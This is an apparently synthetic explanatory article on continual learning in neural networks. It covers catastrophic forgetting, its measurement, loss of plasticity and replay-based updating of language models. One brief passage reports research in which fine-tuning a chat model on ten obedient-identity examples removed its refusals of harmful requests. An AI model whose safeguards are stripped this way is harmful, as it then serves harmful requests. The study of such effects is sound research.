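# Continual learning and the choice of new training data

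## Updating a trained model: two separate problems

Continual learning is the branch of machine learning that studies how to update a trained model on a sequence of new data while keeping what it learned before. The models are mostly neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers called weights. Training sets the weights through many small corrections on example data. Once training stops, the weights stay fixed and don't reflect later events. Training the same network further on newer examples can update it, but tends to damage what it learned earlier. Researchers call a sharp loss of this kind catastrophic forgetting, and most work on continual learning aims to prevent it. They have paid much less attention to where the new examples come from and how to decide which ones the model needs.

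### Why models go out of date

In *General Intelligence Requires Rethinking Exploration*, Jiang, Rocktäschel and Grefenstette (2022) argue that models become outdated because of two properties of any dataset collected in advance. The dataset is incomplete, because there are infinitely many facts about the world, and stationary, because it stops changing once collection ends.

Language models, the networks behind chatbots, show the second property. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, says on its help page *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* that Claude Fable 5 learned from data up to January 2026. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5* page for developers gives the release date as 9 June 2026, so the model was more than four months behind at release. A new release also doesn't always have newer data, as Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 4.8 have the same January cutoff.

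Developers can fill such a gap without changing the weights. On his weblog, the software developer Simon Willison reproduces part of the standing instructions that Anthropic gives to another model, Claude Opus 5. They include a notice about export controls and a suspension, and explain that these events fall after the training cutoff and that Claude knows of them only from the notice. This method works for the few events that somebody thought to write down, but it is poorly suited to conveying a whole year's names, words and habits of speech.

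*Continual Learning* (Verwimp, Aljundi and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment in which Lazaridou and colleagues (2021) trained a language model on news from 1969 to 2017 and tested it on news from the following two years. The model did worse on the newer text, mostly on proper nouns such as "Ardern" and "Khashoggi" and on new coinages such as "MeToo". The group counted 287 words that appeared in no document before 2018. They then updated the model on new articles as these arrived. Its perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, fell by 10% on 2018 and 2019 but rose by 5% on the earlier years. If every year counts equally, the update made the model worse. Whether it was worth doing depends on what people use the model for, since a reader in 2019 presumably cares more about 2019 than about 1974.

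Updating a model involves obtaining new data, selecting the usable part, training the model, testing the result and releasing it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, dated 1 September 2026, describes these steps. Anthropic collected public pages with a web crawler and added public and private datasets, as well as synthetic data generated by other models. It cleaned the collection by removing duplicates and by classification. The model then went through pretraining, in which it learned to predict text, and post-training, which turned it into an assistant. Anthropic tested snapshots of the model along the way and before release. The data ended in June 2026, a shorter lag than its predecessor's. Research on continual learning concerns training and the associated tests, and usually assumes that the data has already been obtained and selected.

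### What continual learning means

The early definition of continual learning had a different emphasis from the present one. In *Is Learning The n-th Thing Any Easier Than Learning The First?* (1995), Thrun asked whether a learner that faces a series of tasks over its lifetime could use knowledge from the first n − 1 to help with the n-th. He tested this on telling a shoe from a pair of sunglasses in photographs. Ordinary methods trained on one image of each classified about 60% of the test images correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. Most methods that also used 100 images of each of five other objects reached about 75%. The gap was smaller with 20 training examples, where the best of these methods scored 90.8% and a standard neural network without the extra images scored 88.4%.

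Thrun's learner had access to the old tasks' data throughout, and he did not measure whether it could still recognise a hammer afterwards. Later researchers withheld the old data and tested whether old abilities survived. In *A Wholistic View of Continual Learning with Deep Neural Networks* (2020), Mundt, Hong and colleagues repeat Thrun's definition and add what they consider its unstated core, that the learner no longer has the earlier data when a new task arrives. This is inaccurate for the 1995 experiments, but it describes well the setting that the field came to study. They also point out that Thrun's definition allows old abilities to decay, while a later definition by Chen and Liu makes preserving them an explicit goal.

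The current sense of "continual learning" combines the two concerns. *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting* (van de Ven, Soures and Kudithipudi, 2024) defines it as incremental learning from a non-stationary stream of data. "Non-stationary" means that the distribution behind the data changes over time. "Incremental" means that new learning adds to what the model knows without overwriting it.

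How hard this is depends on what the model has to infer when it is used. *Three types of incremental learning* (van de Ven, Tuytelaars and Tolias, 2022) distinguishes three forms on this basis. In task-incremental learning, the model is always given the identity of the task, just as a musician who has learned the piano and then the violin can see which instrument is in front of her. In domain-incremental learning, the problem stays the same but the surroundings change, as in learning to drive in different kinds of weather, and the model is not told which surroundings it is in. In class-incremental learning, the model must tell apart a growing number of categories. For example, a model that learns about cats and dogs first and about cows and horses later must distinguish a cat from a cow, even though it never saw the two together in training.

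The same researchers measured the difference on Split MNIST, a toy problem that divides handwritten digits into five pairs and presents the pairs one after another. They compared a network trained on the pairs in sequence, with no protection against forgetting, to one trained on all pairs at once.

| Form | What the network must answer | Accuracy, pairs in sequence | Accuracy, all pairs together |
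|---|---|---|---|
| Task-incremental | Which digit of a given pair is this? | 84.3% | 99.7% |
| Domain-incremental | Is this the first or the second digit of its pair, when the pair is unknown? | 60.1% | 98.6% |
| Class-incremental | Which of the ten digits is this? | 19.9% | 98.2% |

Guessing would give 50% in the first two rows, so the network has forgotten a good deal even where it scores 84.3%. The 19.9% is almost exactly what a network would score if it recognised the last two digits it was trained on and got the other eight wrong every time.

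Language models have their own form of continual learning, called continual pre-training. In *Beyond Static Models*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) describe it as updating a pre-trained language model with new unlabelled text, often from a different domain, while trying to preserve its broad command of language. Lazaridou's news experiment is an example. The news in the stream changed over time, with no list of categories and no announced change of task.

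### Joint retraining as the reference point

The last column of the table shows joint retraining, which means training again on all old and new data together. Researchers use it as the reference point for continual methods. It shows what a network can do with the same examples when their order plays no part. Van de Ven and colleagues note in their 2024 chapter that a network that forgets the first of two tasks when it learns them in turn can learn both when the examples are interleaved, so the forgetting is not caused by a lack of capacity.

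Joint retraining is also common practice. Verwimp and colleagues report that when new data comes in, companies typically discard the trained weights and start again from scratch on all the old and new data. One reason to start from scratch, according to the 2024 chapter, is that continuing to train the existing network on the combined data often gives unsatisfactory results.

The main argument against full retraining is the amount of computing it takes. Verwimp and colleagues mention recent large models that took more than 10,000 GPU-days to train (a GPU is the type of processor that does most of this computing). The new data is usually much smaller than the old, so nearly all of the computing repeats earlier training. Chen and colleagues consider full retraining impractical for large language models that need frequent updates.

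Another reason is that the old data may no longer be available. A small device in someone's home may lack the memory to store it, and privacy rules may forbid keeping it. These may not often be the real obstacles, however. Verwimp and colleagues cite a calculation by Prabhu and colleagues for ImageNet1K, a standard collection of photographs. Storing it costs 66 cents a month and training a model on it once costs $500, so one training run costs as much as 63 years of storage. Deleting the data also doesn't guarantee privacy, because people can sometimes recover training data from the finished model. For an organisation with its own servers and lawful access to its old data, the cost of computing is therefore a much better reason to avoid joint retraining than the cost of storage.

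### Measuring an update

A continual method tries to come close to the result of joint retraining at a lower price, and researchers need numbers to say how close it came. Chaudhry, Dokania and colleagues (2018), in *Riemannian Walk for Incremental Learning*, write $a_{k,j}$ for the accuracy on task $j$ after the model has trained on tasks 1 to $k$ in order. The average accuracy after $k$ tasks is then

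$$A_k = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} a_{k,j}.$$

For forgetting, they take the best score $b_j$ that the model ever had on an earlier task $j$ and subtract its present score. The average over all earlier tasks gives the overall figure:

$$F_k = \frac{1}{k-1}\sum_{j=1}^{k-1} \left(b_j - a_{k,j}\right), \qquad b_j = \max\left(a_{j,j}, \dots, a_{k-1,j}\right).$$

The sum omits the latest task, which the model has had no chance to forget.

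Suppose a model learns three tasks in sequence. It scores 95% on task 1 immediately after learning it, and 92% on task 2 immediately after learning that. After training on task 3, it scores 60% on task 1, 80% on task 2 and 94% on task 3. Its average accuracy is (60 + 80 + 94)/3 = 78%. It has lost 35 points on task 1 and 12 points on task 2, so its average forgetting is (35 + 12)/2 = 23.5 points.

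This calculation assumes that the first scores were the best. If accuracy on task 1 had risen to 97% while the model was learning task 2, which can happen when the tasks are related, forgetting would be 24.5 points. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato's *Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning* (2017) uses a similar measure called backward transfer, the effect of learning a task on performance at earlier ones. It starts from the first score instead of the best and has the opposite sign, so the example gives −23.5 whether or not accuracy rose to 97% along the way. A large negative value means catastrophic forgetting, and a positive value means that later training improved the older skills.

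A low forgetting score can mislead on its own, because a model whose weights hardly moved during an update would forget almost nothing but also learn almost nothing. Chaudhry and colleagues therefore add a measure called intransigence, which is the accuracy of a jointly trained model on the newest task minus the accuracy of the updated model on that task. If joint training would have given 96% on task 3, intransigence in the example is 2 points. The model learned the new task nearly as well as it could have, but lost accuracy on the old ones.

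### The question of which data to use

All of these measures depend on someone having already supplied tasks 1, 2 and 3. Outside the laboratory, updating a model poses two problems: how to train on new data without losing old abilities, and which data to train on.

Jiang and colleagues objected in 2022 that continual learning addresses only the first problem. Their running example is a virtual assistant that answers questions, buys products and hails cabs by operating other software. If its developers train it once on a fixed dataset, it soon falls behind new events and products. Jiang and colleagues grant that continual learning offers dependable ways to update a model once new data has arrived, but argue that it leaves open which data the update needs and where to get it. This objection to the field's scope would stand even if every method against forgetting worked perfectly, because an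 assistant updated on the wrong data would still lack the information its users ask for.

Mundt and colleagues had made a similar complaint two years earlier. They called the identification of suitable data the "complementary question" to the one studied in continual learning, and credited a neighbouring field, active learning, with working on it. Active learning is the study of which examples in an unlabelled pool are worth paying someone to label. Verwimp and colleagues, a group of continual learning specialists that includes Mundt, have since conceded much of the point. In a paper that grew out of a March 2023 seminar on continual learning, they acknowledge that work in the field typically begins once new data is available and seldom considers how that data comes about.

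Active learning answers only part of the objection, however, because it needs an existing pool of data. Jiang and colleagues call choosing what to train on from such a pool prioritized training. Active collection means deciding what new data to obtain before any pool exists, and they would base that decision on how much the model stands to learn. Suppose the pool for the assistant's next update consists of last year's recorded shopping sessions. A good selection method can pick out the most instructive sessions, but no selection method can teach the assistant to use a shop that opened last month and appears in none of them.

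## Why training on new data erases old knowledge

McCloskey and Cohen drew attention to catastrophic forgetting in 1989 by teaching addition to a neural network, to see whether such networks could model human memory. According to *Is There "Catastrophic Interference" in Connectionist Networks?* (Hetherington and Seidenberg, 1989), the network had 28 input units that coded a problem such as 1 + 3, 50 units in a middle layer, and 24 output units that coded the answer. It learned all the sums when they came in mixed order. McCloskey and Cohen then taught it the 17 sums that involve a one until it made no errors, and went on to the 17 sums that involve a two. After one pass through the twos, it answered 57% of the ones correctly, and after two passes, 30%. According to *Catastrophic Forgetting in Connectionist Networks* (French, 1999), its accuracy on the ones fell to 1% within ten passes and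 to zero by the fifteenth. People who learn one list of word pairs and then a conflicting list also forget the first, but gradually.

The sums don't even conflict, since 1 + 3 is 4 regardless of what 2 + 3 is. French attributes the loss to the single set of weights that all the examples share. Shared weights let a network generalise from one sum to another, but they also mean that a correction for 2 + 3 can disturb the answer to 1 + 3. Some early remedies reduced the overlap between examples inside the network, but the network then generalised worse.

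### How one example disturbs another

Training reduces a number called the loss, which measures how wrong the model's predictions are. The gradient of the loss lists, for each weight, how fast the loss rises as that weight increases. Gradient descent takes small steps in the opposite direction. Let $\theta$ be the weights, $\eta$ the step size, and $g_{\text{old}}$ and $g_{\text{new}}$ the gradients of the loss on the old and the new data. One step on the new data changes the old loss by

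$$L_{\text{old}}(\theta - \eta\, g_{\text{new}}) - L_{\text{old}}(\theta) \approx -\eta\; g_{\text{old}} \cdot g_{\text{new}}.$$

The dot product on the right multiplies the two gradients entry by entry and adds up the results. If it is positive, the step also lowers the loss on the old data. If it is negative, the step raises that loss, and if it is zero, the loss stays about the same.

At the end of training on the old data, the old gradient is close to zero, so the first step on new data does almost no damage. The damage builds up as the weights move away. After a total displacement $\Delta$, the old loss has risen by roughly

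$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\Delta^{\top} H \Delta,$$

where the matrix $H$, the curvature, records how sharply the old loss bends upwards in each direction. Movement in a flat direction is free. In a steep direction it is expensive, and twice the distance costs four times as much.

For a model that outputs probabilities, Fisher information gives a practical estimate of this curvature. It measures how strongly the model's predictions change when a given weight changes. For weight $i$ it is

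$$F_i = \mathbb{E}\left[\left(\frac{\partial \log p_\theta(y \mid x)}{\partial \theta_i}\right)^{2}\right],$$

averaged over old inputs $x$ and over answers $y$ drawn from the model's own predictions. If the model fits the old data well and one ignores interactions between weights, the old loss rises by about $\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i F_i \Delta_i^2$. Elastic weight consolidation, a well-known method against forgetting, uses these numbers to decide which weights to hold in place.

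A model with two weights illustrates all of this. It predicts $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$, and its initial weights, (1, 0), fit the old example $x = (1, 0)$, $y = 1$ exactly. For the new example, $x = (1, 1)$, $y = 0$, the model predicts 1, which is too high by 1. With half the squared error as the loss, the gradient is the error times the input, so it points along (1, 1) and every step lowers both weights by the same amount. Training stops at (0.5, −0.5), where the prediction for the new example is 0 and the prediction for the old example has fallen from 1 to 0.5.

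The quadratic formula gives the same damage. Only the first weight affects the old prediction, so the old loss has curvature 1 in the first weight and 0 in the second. The first weight moved by 0.5, so the formula gives ½ × 1 × 0.5² = 0.125. This is exactly the new value of the old loss, ½ × (0.5 − 1)².

The model had enough capacity to keep the old knowledge, since the weights (1, −1) would have fitted both examples. It forgot because gradient descent divided the correction equally between a weight that the old prediction depended on and one that it didn't. The new example alone gives no reason to prefer changing either weight. The damage also depends on which new example the model learns. With $x = (0, 1)$, only the second weight would have moved, and the old prediction would have stayed at 1 whatever the new target was.

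In *How catastrophic can catastrophic forgetting be in linear regression?*, Evron, Moroshko and colleagues (2022) study linear models that have more weights than any one task can determine. They train the models to convergence on one task after another and assume that some single set of weights fits every task. On each task, training ends at the nearest weights that fit it, just as (0.5, −0.5) is the closest solution to (1, 0) in the example. When the model sees two tasks once each and a single angle $\theta$ separates them, the worst-case forgetting is proportional to $\cos^2\theta\,(1-\cos^2\theta)$. This is zero at 0° and 90° and greatest at 45°, the angle between (1, 0) and (1, 1), so the most harmful new data is partly related to the old. Evron and colleagues note that earlier experiments with deep networks found the same pattern.

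The assumption that one set of weights can fit all the data fails when a fact changes. If a country changes its prime minister, the question "Who is the prime minister?" has a new answer, and no weights can give both the old answer and the new one. In that case, the update is meant to overwrite the old answer.

Repeating old tasks reduces forgetting. If the two-weight model is trained again on the old example and then on the new one, its prediction for the old example ends at 0.75, and another round brings it to 0.875. Evron and colleagues prove that forgetting shrinks towards zero when compatible tasks repeat in a fixed cycle or in random order. There is no such guarantee when the model trains on each task only once, and the same researchers construct long sequences of such tasks after which it has lost nearly everything it learned from the earlier ones.

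### Capacity and learning rate in language models

The two-weight model had room for both examples, but a language model may not. In *Forgetting in Language Models*, Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026) cite estimates that such models can store 2 to 4 bits per weight. To see what happens near this limit, they trained two versions of a model with 6 million weights on English and Spanish text, one on 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) per weight and the other on 17,000, or about 100 billion in all. They then trained both further on Spanish, with a penalty for changing their predictions on text the models had generated, which is a form of replay. The lightly trained version improved in Spanish without getting worse in English. The heavily trained version got worse in English whenever it improved in Spanish, and a stronger penalty reduced both changes. In a related test of models that differed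 in size but had reached the same loss before the update, the larger ones forgot less.

Small models trained for a very long time are common because they are cheap to run. Marek and colleagues give 7 to 20 tokens per weight as the best use of a training budget, and up to 60,000 for models designed to be cheap to run. So the models that run on a phone may be among the hardest to update.

A model with spare capacity can still forget because of how it trains. Marek and colleagues trained 6-million-weight models to the same loss on English, then to the same loss on Spanish at different learning rates (the step size $\eta$). Models trained on Spanish at lower rates forgot less English but needed proportionally more steps, and below a certain rate, forgetting stopped decreasing. A high rate during the English stage also reduced forgetting. Earlier studies had linked high rates to flatter minima,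 which would mean a smaller $H$ in the quadratic formula.

With the penalty on self-generated text, the models could learn at a high rate and still forget little. The method also worked on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a public model with about a billion weights, which learned the hardware language Verilog from around 200,000 examples and kept almost all of its accuracy on tests of science and general knowledge. It was the only model of this size in the study. Most of the experiments used models with at most 46 million weights and a single update, so they give little evidence about what happens over a long series of updates.

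### Lost access and lost knowledge

A network that scores poorly on an old task may still retain some knowledge of it. Hetherington and Seidenberg suspected this in 1989. They repeated the arithmetic experiment until their network got only 12.5% of the ones right, then retrained it on the ones mixed with the threes, which it had never seen. It got 86.3% of the ones right after three passes and 97.5% after five. It relearned the ones faster than it learned the threes, although a fresh network learned the two sets equally easily, so some trace of the ones had evidently survived in the weights. French cautions that later studies found cases of catastrophic forgetting without this quick recovery.

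Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) called recoverable forgetting "spurious" in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*. They trained a language model on statements about 100,000 invented people, each with six attributes, such as a birthday and an employer. They then taught it to answer questions about those people, and finally to answer questions about 20,000 new ones. Within the first 150 steps of this last stage, accuracy on the original people fell from nearly 100% to about 10%.

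To test whether the model still stored the facts, Zheng and colleagues briefly retrained it on half of the old questions and tested it on the other half. The retraining could restore the model's ability to answer such questions, but it included none of the tested facts. Accuracy on the held-out half returned to nearly 100% after those 150 steps, and to 96% even at the end of the last stage. On this evidence, the model had lost about 4% of the facts, although judging by its ordinary score it had lost most of them.

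They also report a case from safety training. Training Llama-2-7B-Chat on ten examples of taking on an obedient identity cut its rate of resisting harmful requests from 100% to 0%, and training on ten examples of refusals brought it back to about 99%. This is weaker evidence because the ten refusals might simply have taught the model to refuse again, and a model that refused everything would score 100% on the test.

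Researchers can also look for surviving knowledge in a network's internal activations. *Anatomy of Catastrophic Forgetting* (Ramasesh, Dyer and Raghu, 2020) fitted a linear classifier to the activations of image networks that had forgotten a task. For two of the network types, the classifier came within about one percentage point of the accuracy before forgetting. The features needed for the old task were still present, but the network's own output no longer used them properly. Fitting the classifier requires labelled old examples, so the method is more useful for detecting surviving knowledge than for restoring performance.

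*Real Time Detection and Quantitative Analysis of Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning* (Wang, 2025) describes an automatic test that identifies the type of forgetting during training. On language models with 3 to 32 billion weights, the test is correct in 86.2% to 90.6% of cases.

Why would a model lose access to facts that it still stores? Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, found an explanation that again comes down to a dot product. They treat a fact as a link from a key, which represents the question, to an answer. Training on $n$ new facts moves the model's internal state $h_a$ for an old fact $a$ at the rate

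$$\dot h_a = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{b} (k_b \cdot k_a)\, \delta_b,$$

where $k_a$ and $k_b$ are the keys of the old fact and of a new fact $b$, and $\delta_b$ is the gradient of the error on the new fact. In the two-weight model, the keys are just the inputs: (1, 0) and (1, 1) overlap, while (1, 0) and (0, 1) don't.

Questions about people's home towns all have the same form, so their keys overlap. If the new answers all come from one half of a list of cities, the errors on the new facts push in a common direction, and the internal states of all the facts shift together towards that half. Old facts with answers in the other half become unreadable, but the differences between their internal states survive. The shift later reverses because the network rescales every internal state to a fixed length, so a large common part shrinks the part specific to each fact. Once the network has learned the new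 facts individually, this shrinking hurts them too, and further training undoes the shift. In the experiments, recall of the old facts collapsed and then partly recovered, although the network never saw them again. A slower drift, different for each fact, caused permanent loss. When the new answers came from the whole list, recall declined slowly without collapsing.

Palit and colleagues found the same collapse in OLMo 2 1B, a public language model with about a billion weights. Recall of old facts recovered when the new facts were about invented people with random employers and cities, but not when they were about real products. A product's type hints at its manufacturer, as a car suggests a carmaker, so the common shift kept helping the model guess and training never reversed it. Removing the strongest direction from each weight update restored most of the old facts in both cases, while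 removing a random direction of the same size had no effect. This is good evidence that the facts were hidden. The comparison between people and products is less secure, because the two sets differ in other ways and the researchers tested only one pretrained model.

The usual measures of forgetting can't separate the two kinds of loss, because they only compare scores before and after an update. If scores drop sharply, the model may need only a few reminder examples, or it may need training on the material again. Developers can find out which with little effort by running a recovery test on held-out questions.

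### Loss of plasticity

Long training can also damage a network's ability to learn anything new, which is called plasticity. Forgetting and loss of plasticity are separate problems, and either can happen without the other. The two-weight model, for example, forgets but can keep learning new examples indefinitely. *Plastic Learning with Deep Fourier Features* (2024) presents theory and experiments showing that linear networks keep their plasticity even with many layers.

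Ordinary deep networks do not keep their ability to learn as they train on one task after another. In *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024) trained an image network on thousands of tasks in a row. For each task, the network trained on 1,200 pictures and then had to tell two kinds of object apart. It classified up to 88% of the test pictures correctly on the early tasks. Although the tasks did not get harder, by the 2,000th it did little better than a linear network, or worse, at every learning rate the researchers tried.

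In another experiment, they added five classes of pictures at a time and kept training on all the old ones, which removed the usual cause of forgetting. At first the network did better than one trained from scratch on the same classes. After 40 classes it fell behind, and with all 100 its accuracy was 5% lower. This helps explain why companies often start from scratch even when they have all their old data.

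The damage can be much worse in reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error from rewards. A simulated four-legged robot improved at walking for about 3 million training steps and then got worse. By 20 million steps it failed every attempt, although its surroundings had not changed.

Inside these networks, many units had become dormant, meaning that they were almost never active, others had become near copies of each other, and the weights had grown. Dohare and colleagues argue that a new network learns well partly because its random starting weights give it a variety of units to build on, and that training gradually uses this variety up. Their remedy, continual backpropagation, keeps adding some back. It scores each unit in the middle layers by its utility $u$, a running average of how much the unit contributes to the next layer:

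$$u \leftarrow 0.99\,u + 0.01\,|h| \sum_k |w_k|,$$

where $h$ is the unit's present output and the $w_k$ are the weights on its outgoing connections. Each training step then goes as follows:

1. Update all the weights by gradient descent in the usual way.
2. Add one to the age of every unit and recalculate its utility.
3. In each layer, count the units older than a set threshold, multiply the count by a small replacement rate, and add the result to a running total.
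4. When a layer's total exceeds one, take the least useful of these older units. Give it new random incoming weights, set its outgoing weights, utility and age to zero, and subtract one from the total.

The new unit's outgoing weights start at zero, so it does not affect the output until training changes them. Without the age threshold, it would be replaced again immediately because it would have the lowest utility in the layer. Replacements are rare, with about one every 200 steps in a layer of 512 units at a replacement rate of 0.00001.

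Continual backpropagation removed the loss of plasticity in the test with 100 classes and performed best on the long series of picture pairs. For the walking robot, it also needed a small penalty on large weights. That penalty alone helped in many cases, but several standard techniques, including dropout and the Adam optimiser, worsened the loss of plasticity. A later method by Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues resets single weights instead of whole units. According to *Restoring Neural Network Plasticity for Faster Transfer Learning* (2026), it chooses the weights either by their size or by their size times their gradient.

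### Plasticity in language models

Dohare and colleagues considered a systematic study of large language models too expensive to attempt. In *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026) began with smaller models. They trained eight GPT-type models, with between 5 million and 314 million weights (not counting the vocabulary table), on a repeating cycle of eight languages, 5 billion tokens at a time. After each cycle, they trained a copy of each model on Vietnamese, which was not among the eight, and measured how quickly it learned.

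All the models first became better at learning Vietnamese and later worse, except the two smallest, which got worse from the start. The changes were small. The largest model's score improved by a little over 1.5% before the trend turned. Larger models held out longer, and the turning point followed the rule

$$T = 1.3 \times 10^{-5}\, P^{0.8269},$$

where $P$ is the number of weights and $T$ the number of 5-billion-token blocks. Because the exponent is below one, doubling the size of a model less than doubles the time until its plasticity declines.

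The three models that Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues trained on a steady mixture of all eight languages also got worse in the end, so changing languages was not the only cause. The researchers found no reliable warning sign inside the networks. In the model with 106 million weights, the weights shrank for a time while learning got worse. In the model with 12 million, which declined most, the share of dormant units stopped rising early. It is therefore uncertain whether replacing dormant units would help, and the researchers did not try it.

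Loss of plasticity has thus appeared in language models trained on real text, but only in models far smaller than the leading ones. For a model with 1 billion weights, the rule predicts a decline after 1.8 trillion tokens. This fits Springer and colleagues (2025), who found that models of this size became harder to adapt after more than 2 trillion. For a model with 7 billion weights, the rule predicts a decline after about 9 trillion tokens, and Springer and colleagues saw no consistent effect at 2 trillion. Both predictions are for models much larger than those the rule was fitted to. Both amount to between 1,000 and 2,000 tokens per weight, far more than the 7 to 20 that make the best use of a given amount of training compute, and far less than the 60,000 used for some small models. If the rule holds, these small models are likely to lose plasticity first, and they also have the least spare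 capacity for new facts.

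## Mixing old data into the update

The most direct remedy for forgetting is to keep some of the old data and train on it alongside the new. Researchers call this replay or experience replay. In the two-weight example, training on the old and new examples together brings the weights to (1, −1), which fits both.

Training proceeds in batches, groups of examples that jointly determine one correction to the weights. Suppose a share $p$ of every batch is old data. Each step then follows a mixture of the two gradients, and the loss on the old data changes by about

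$$-\eta\left[(1-p)\; g_{\text{old}} \cdot g_{\text{new}} + p\, \lVert g_{\text{old}} \rVert^2\right].$$

The first term is the interference from the previous section, slightly reduced, and it can still raise the old loss. The second term always lowers the old loss. It is close to zero at the start of an update, when the model still fits the old data, and it grows as the weights move away, so replay acts like a spring pulling the model back.

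### Filling the memory and mixing the batches

A developer with enough disk space can simply keep everything. If the memory has room for only $M$ examples and the data arrives as a stream of unknown length, the standard way to fill it is reservoir sampling:

1. Store the first $M$ examples.
2. When the $n$-th example arrives, accept it with probability $M/n$.
3. If it is accepted, let it replace a stored example picked at random.

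After every step, each example seen so far has the same chance, $M/n$, of being in the memory. For the newest example, this follows from the rule. An older example was in the memory with probability $M/(n-1)$ before the step, and the new example replaces it with probability $M/n \times 1/M = 1/n$, so its chance is now $M/(n-1) \times (n-1)/n = M/n$. If the memory holds 100 examples, each of the first 1,000 has a 10% chance of being there after the 1,000th step. The memory roughly matches the proportions of the stream, so a task that supplies 90% of the data takes up about 90% of the memory.

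In *Revisiting Replay and Gradient Alignment for Continual Pre-Training of Large Language Models*, Abbes, Subbaraj and colleagues (2025) fix the share of old data in each batch, at 25% or 50% in their experiments. They point out that drawing every batch at random from everything seen so far makes learning slower and slower, because each new example is one among an ever larger number.

The main drawback of replay is the extra computation. If replayed examples make up a fraction $p$ of the training data, training on all the new data takes $1/(1-p)$ times as many steps, which is a third more at 25% replay and twice as many at 50%. The alternative is to keep the total fixed and drop some new data. With a total of 100 billion tokens, 5% replay means 95 billion new tokens and 5 billion old ones.

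### The recipe for continual pre-training

The standard recipe for updating a language model on a large body of new text comes from Ibrahim, Thérien and colleagues (2024), in *Simple and Scalable Strategies to Continually Pre-train Large Language Models*. It deals with the learning rate as well as with forgetting. Developers usually lower the learning rate during training, often to a tenth of its peak, and a model that resumes at this low rate adapts poorly to new data. The recipe has three parts:

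1. Raise the learning rate back to its original peak over the first 1% of the update.
2. Lower it again along a cosine curve, $\eta = \eta_{\min} + \tfrac{1}{2}(\eta_{\max} - \eta_{\min})(1 + \cos \pi s)$, where $s$ runs from 0 to 1 over the rest of the update.
3. Take a fixed share of each batch from the old data.

Mixing in old data is needed partly because raising the learning rate increases both learning and forgetting. How long the increase takes hardly matters. Ibrahim and colleagues tried increases lasting between 0% and 2% of the update and found similar results after 50 billion tokens.

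The experiments started with models trained on 300 billion tokens of the Pile, an English text collection from 2020. The new data was either 300 billion tokens of SlimPajama, a newer English collection, or 200 billion tokens of German web text. Each comparison was between updates that used the same amount of compute. The table gives the final loss on each collection, where lower is better.

| Model size and new data | Training | Loss on old data | Loss on new data | Average |
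|---|---|---|---|---|
| 405 million weights, English | No replay | 2.44 | 2.50 | 2.47 |
| | 5% replay | 2.23 | 2.51 | 2.37 |
| | Joint retraining | 2.17 | 2.53 | 2.35 |
| 405 million weights, German | No replay | 3.56 | 1.11 | 2.34 |
| | 25% replay | 2.33 | 1.16 | 1.75 |
| | Joint retraining | 2.26 | 1.25 | 1.75 |
| 10 billion weights, English | No replay | 1.98 | 2.00 | 1.99 |
| | 5% replay | 1.79 | 2.00 | 1.89 |
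| | Joint retraining | 1.72 | 2.02 | 1.87 |

In every case, the average came within 0.02 of joint retraining. Not counting the training of the original model, the update took half as much computing as joint retraining for the English data and 40% as much for the German. Although the averages were close, the updated models were slightly worse than the jointly trained ones on old data and slightly better on new data.

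Without replay, the German update raised the loss on the old data by 1.39. Even 1% replay cut this rise by more than half, to 0.66, and 25% replay cut it to 0.16. Replay of 50% reduced it further, to 0.07, but at that level the model learned noticeably less German.

These results are for a single update on a large, mixed collection. When Ibrahim and colleagues fed a model one type of text at a time, the results were poor, and they advise mixing types where possible. They tested their largest model only on the milder change, from one English dataset to another. But they report that the recipe worked at greater scale when the Chinese company DeepSeek continued training one of its models on 6 trillion tokens with 30% replay. The model became much better at programming and kept most of its general language ability. DeepSeek began from a copy saved before the final lowering of the learning rate,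 so it didn't need to raise the rate again.

### How much old data is enough

Later work made the choice of replay share more predictable. Bethune, Grangier and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection*, studied fine-tuning, which is further training on a small specialised dataset. They ran 1,500 experiments on models with 41 million to 1.27 billion weights, using 12 kinds of text and between 300,000 and 30 million tokens of new data. The loss on the old data after fine-tuning followed the formula

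$$L = L_0 + A\,\frac{D^{\beta}}{\left((1 + Bp)\,N\right)^{\alpha}} + E,$$

where $L_0$ is the loss before fine-tuning, $D$ the number of new tokens, $N$ the number of weights and $p$ the replay share. The other letters are constants fitted separately for each kind of text.

For computer code, the fitted values are $A = 85$, $B = 1512$, $\alpha = 0.61$, $\beta = 0.33$ and $E = 0.05$. According to the formula, training a model with 109 million weights on 30 million tokens of code without replay raises its loss on old data by about 0.36. With 1% replay, the factor $1 + Bp$ is about 16, so the model forgets as if it were 16 times larger, and the loss rises by only about 0.11. Nearly half of that rise is the constant $E$. Bethune and colleagues attribute $E$ to resuming training at a higher learning rate, which undoes some of the benefit of lowering the rate at the end of the original training.

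The value of replay depends on how unfamiliar the new data is. The same 1% reduces the middle term of the formula almost thirtyfold for mathematics problems, which differ a lot from ordinary web text, but only halves it for Wikipedia. When Bethune and colleagues fitted the formula to models of up to 334 million weights and up to 3 million new tokens, it predicted the results of the larger runs with an average error of 0.83%. A developer can therefore choose a replay share from short experiments on small models.

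Bethune and colleagues recommend 1% old data as a rule of thumb. This is much less than the 25% in the German experiment, but their fine-tuning sets were thousands of times smaller than the German text, and the model had less time to drift. In one of their runs, the model had seen only about 600,000 old tokens by the time it performed best on the new data. The old tokens need some variety, because a model that trains on a very small set of them many times memorises that set and forgets the rest of the old data.

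Replay can also help with the new task itself. Kotha and Liang (*Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning*, 2026) trained models with 150 million weights on 4 million tokens of mathematics, code or instructions, and mixed general web text back in. The best mixtures lowered the loss on the new task. To match them without replay, a model would have needed up to 1.87 times as much task data. This is surprising because mixed batches resemble the task less than batches of task data alone. Bethune and colleagues saw a similar effect when new data was scarce. They attribute it to reduced overfitting, since a model that trains only on a small dataset soon starts to memorise it.

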